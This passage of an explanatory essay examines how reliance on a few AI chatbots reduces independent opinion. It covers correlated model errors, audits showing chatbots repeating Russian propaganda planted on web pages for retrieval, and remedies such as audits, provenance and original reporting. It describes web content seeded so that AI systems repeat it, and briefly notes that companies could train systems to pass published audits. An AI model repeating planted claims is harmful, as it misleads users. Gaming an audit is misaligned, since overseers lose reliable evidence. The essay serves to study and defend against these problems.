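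Larger trials give the propagandist fewer misleading results to use. With 100 patients in each trial, 13% of the results point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than 0.1% do. Adding scientists may not help, because a policy maker who still listens to only ten of them gains nothing, while the propagandist has more results to choose from.

A propagandist can also pay for trials and publish only the convenient ones. The cheapest way to do this is to make each trial tiny. Out of 1,000 trials with one patient each, about 450 would end in failure, and publishing only those would make the treatment look useless. Weatherall and colleagues found that sharing other people's results is often more effective than funding trials this way, as well as cheaper and harder to detect.

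The model leaves out the kind of vigilance that Fang and colleagues described, because its policy makers never ask why they are receiving so much bad news. They also count a result twice if it arrives from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence. The model shows that the propagandist's strategy can work, but not how long it delayed action on smoking.

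In another version of the model, which is closer to a population that relies on one AI system, the policy makers get all their information from a single well-meaning journalist. If the journalist reports one result for each side in every round, the policy makers still approach the truth, but often much more slowly than if the journalist picked two results at random. Reporting one result for each side never did better than random selection in the simulations. An AI system that summarises research for millions of people also has to choose which studies to mention, and its choices can mislead them even if every study is genuine.

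### Do rival systems make different mistakes?

Colin could ask a second chatbot, but this helps less if the two systems tend to be wrong about the same things. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) argues that when many people consult the same AI models, the number of independent opinions shrinks from the number of people to the number of models. It puts the number of major models at three to five, and if those models make similar errors, the effective number of independent opinions would be even smaller.

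Suppose three systems are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, then when one system is wrong, the chance that the other two are also wrong is 1%. But if half of each system's errors come from a shared cause that makes all three wrong, the chance is about 50%.

Several AI systems can repeat the same error because they draw on the same web page. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes "Bixonimania", an apparently invented disease that first appeared in preprints under the name of a researcher who did not exist. Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT all repeated the claim, and so did human researchers who relied on AI output. A user who checked one of these systems against another could have taken their agreement as confirmation. The researchers who wrote about the disease also added to the pages that the systems could find.

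Combining answers seems to help with numerical estimates. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) ran 960 prompts on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering eight estimation tasks. Combining several answers reduced the average percentage error by up to 37 points, whether the answers came from one model or from different ones. The models also tended to give wider ranges when their estimates were further from the truth, so a wide range would give a user some warning.

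Averaging repeated answers from one model removes only the part of the error that varies between answers. If the true figure is 100 and a model's answers scatter around 120, their average will be close to 120. Adding a second model whose answers scatter around 90 would bring the combined average to about 105, but adding one whose answers also centred on 120 would not improve it. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, similarly distinguishes models whose estimates merely differ from models whose errors are only weakly correlated. Estimates of 120, 140 and 160 differ widely, but all are too high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that such shared errors limit the gain from combining small models on questions that call for a rough calculation.

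### Material planted for AI systems

Many AI systems search the web before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone who can get a page into the results can influence the answer without changing the model. NewsGuard, the company whose ratings Aslett and colleagues used, has tested how often this spreads propaganda. Sadeghi, NewsGuard's editor for AI and foreign influence, helps run these audits and describes them in *AI and Data Voids* (2025).

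NewsGuard's analysts take false claims from the company's database and ask ten leading chatbots about them, posing as, for example, a voter or a worried parent. In July 2024 the chatbots repeated claims from a Russian operation called Storm-1516 in 31.75% of cases. Some of the claims came from sites that looked like local newspapers, with names like the "Boston Times". In March 2025 the analysts tested claims from the Pravda network, about 150 sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week. The chatbots repeated these claims a third of the time and often cited the network's own articles.

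One such claim was that a Russian strike in January 2025 had killed a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen while he was training Ukrainian forces. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Hardly any web pages had mentioned the name before, so the false reports filled a data void, and several chatbots repeated them.

The analysts asked only about subjects on which false claims were circulating, so these percentages don't measure how often chatbots repeat false claims in ordinary use. If one question in 1,000 touched on such a claim and chatbots repeated it a third of the time, one answer in 3,000 would contain it. The audits also can't show how much of the repetition came from deliberate attempts to influence AI systems and how much from a lack of better pages. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells AI companies corrections for false claims. The chatbots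 have changed since 2025, and NPR's 2026 test found that they handled foreign propaganda surprisingly well.

But a newer study found planted material in the answers of more recent systems. Miller, Perry and Devine's *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos, tested five leading models on material from the "Foundation to Battle Injustice", which Miller (2026) describes in *AI Manipulation* as a Russian influence operation under sanctions. According to his summary, 16.6% of 3,000 responses served the operation's purpose, and another 30.9% discussed its claims without warning that the source was under sanctions or illegitimate. The second group could include answers that disputed a claim on its merits, so adding the two figures could overstate how often the models misled anyone. The Demos and NewsGuard figures come from different claims, models and scoring rules, so they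 don't show whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

The responses cited the operation's content through 437 different links, on sites that repeated one another. As with the three neighbours, 437 links to copies of one story are only one source. The researchers also found that 98% of the operation's pages they examined let AI companies' software copy their text without limit.

Companies do this as well as governments. Miller counts more than 50 that help clients appear in AI answers. Most of that work is presumably ordinary advertising, but the dealers who invented "exhaust bloom" could hire such a company to make sure chatbots found their four pages.

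### When fewer people open the source

Marchal and colleagues note that AI systems often replace searching. A reader who is satisfied with the answer doesn't need to open the page it came from, so the publisher loses a visit. Suppose a local newspaper earns 2p per visit, and its investigation of the town's garages brings 100,000 visits. That earns £2,000, which pays for the reporter's time. If 60% of those readers get the findings from a chatbot instead, the paper earns £800 and may not pay for another investigation. Without one, a chatbot asked about the garages the following year would have only the garages' own claims to summarise.

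The source also loses readers who might have noticed a mistake. If Ruth had opened the article, she might have written to the editor about a passage on exhaust smoke. If she only sees the article as one sentence in a summary, she can't correct it unless she follows the link.

Propaganda doesn't depend on income from readers, so it could fill the gap. At *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, the retired admiral Mark Montgomery said this was already happening: traditional media had left a big void in the content that language models cite, and authoritarian governments were eager to fill it. He was introducing a discussion and didn't present a measurement. The 98% figure from Demos is consistent with his claim, but it covers only one operation and comes without a comparable figure for newspapers.

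### Reasons to worry less

Mercier argues that people rarely change their minds just because a message reaches them, and the persuasive effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded after some months. Sadeghi accepts that several analyses found the fears about AI and the 2024 elections largely overblown. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* summarises an Alan Turing Institute report on crises between July 2024 and December 2025. The report found that in the elections among these crises, AI-related threats mostly confused voters and did not decisively change the outcome.

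This is good evidence about propaganda that people did not ask for and often had reasons to resist. It is less relevant to Colin, who has no opinion on exhaust smoke and has asked for one. A population that asks one system such questions can be wrong about thousands of small matters even if no one has tried to persuade it.

The calculation about 1,001 people also assumes that they were independent before the chatbot arrived. In reality, they may all have read the same newspaper. If that newspaper was right 80% of the time, switching to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would halve how often they are all wrong together. People with poor sources could gain the most, as the least accurate group in the CANDY study did. Despite their warnings, Yang and colleagues think AI could improve how societies form beliefs more than any earlier tool, though not by default.

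A shared mistake can also be easier to correct than many separate ones. If a million people get the same wrong answer and one in 1,000 knows as much as Ruth, 1,000 people can notice it. If one in 100 of them reports it, the company receives ten reports, and one correction reaches everyone who asks later. Nobody could track down and correct 400 people who had each made their own mistake. But this works only if people can report errors and the company acts on them. Sadeghi points out that conversations with chatbots are private, so there is no public post for a critic to find and flag. Even after a correction, the people who already got the wrong answer won't hear about it.

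Comparing answers from rival systems does sometimes expose a misleading one. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, all except DeepSeek's identified it as a Russian atrocity. DeepSeek's repeated the Chinese government's position. A user who had asked DeepSeek's chatbot and any of the others would have seen that they disagreed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, calls the evidence on emerging AI risks uneven. It considers the evidence strong for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media, but says that for others, especially risks from future systems, the evidence comes from models, theory and laboratory studies. Sullivan's and Weatherall's models belong in the second group if applied to AI, since neither team studied AI systems.

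### What could restore the lost checks?

A citation gives users back the chance to look at the source, though in the experiments described earlier, some people checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot again. The cited source can also be unreliable. When Mistral's chatbot repeated a false story about a Ukrainian interpreter, it cited the Pravda article that contained the story. The link helps readers who look up who runs the site, but it may reassure those who don't. Even so, a few careful readers are enough to catch a mistake that reached many people, if they have somewhere to report it.

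Provenance records would show where a claim started and which pages copied it. People could then count independent sources properly again, because the records would reveal that 437 links came from one operation or that Theresa, Ursula and Vera were all quoting Luke. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for this, along with "knowledge sanctuaries" meant to protect people's ability to cope without AI. *Adversarial Social Epistemology for Assemblies of Humans and Large Language Models* (Moldoveanu and Baum, 2026) outlines methods for auditing the chains of testimony and inference behind public statements. Both proposals are untested designs. Even a perfect record would not show whether the original source was lying.

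Outside audits provide a comparison that people can no longer get by asking their neighbours when their neighbours use the same system. Such audits already exist, and they can cover more than falsehoods. For instance, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* compared how often models refused to write flyers and poems criticising the authorities in different jurisdictions.

A fault found in an audit may not get fixed. In May 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods from other unreliable sites, so blocking known sites was evidently not enough. Companies could also train a system to pass a published audit, so auditors need to keep some of their questions secret. An auditor with a product to sell should let others check the results.

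When a company discloses changes to a system, people can tell that their past experience of it may no longer apply. If Colin has found a chatbot reliable for a year, that record is a reason to trust it, in the way Hume described. But the company can replace the model overnight, and the record then describes a system he no longer uses. Cardiff University's *Depending on others for knowledge* makes this point about any network in which everyone listens to one source. If the source changes its mind, the listeners lose whatever good position they had and may not notice.

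If Colin got a notice that the model had changed, he would know to be careful, but not about what. To find out, somebody has to ask the old and new versions the same questions. With 1,000 questions, an auditor would very probably notice a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85%, but could easily miss a change that affected only answers about exhaust smoke.

Using several systems restores disagreement, but it makes the average person less accurate if the added systems are worse. Suppose a third of the 1,001 people keep the chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and the others divide equally between two rivals that are right 80% of the time. If all three make independent errors, the majority will be right 93% of the time instead of 90%, but the average person will be right only 83% of the time. If the rivals were right only 75% of the time, the majority would still be right 90% of the time, and the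 average person would be right 80% of the time.

It may be better for each person to use the best system and ask another only when the answer matters. Institutions can spread their risk in a similar way. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026), Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues recommend that governments avoid buying all their AI from the same supplier. Of these remedies, combining systems has the most direct experimental support, from Brenne and Meske. But their tasks were numerical estimates that nobody had tried to corrupt, so the results may not apply to planted stories.

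Funding for original reporting restores the observations that other remedies depend on. Citations, audits and rival systems can't help if the only page about a garage is the garage's own. The chatbot audits offer some indirect support for funding. The chatbots did well on Bucha, which news organisations had covered thoroughly in many languages, and worse in languages with less fact-checking and a weaker press. But the subjects and countries compared were very different, and the audits didn't test the effect of funding.

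In Weatherall and colleagues' simulations, spending a fixed research budget on a few large studies protected policy makers better than spending it on many small ones, because small studies gave the propagandist more misleading results to choose from. The same may be true of journalism. One reporter who takes a car with a known fault to every garage in town gives all the AI systems accurate information that they couldn't get from ten websites rewriting the garage's press release.
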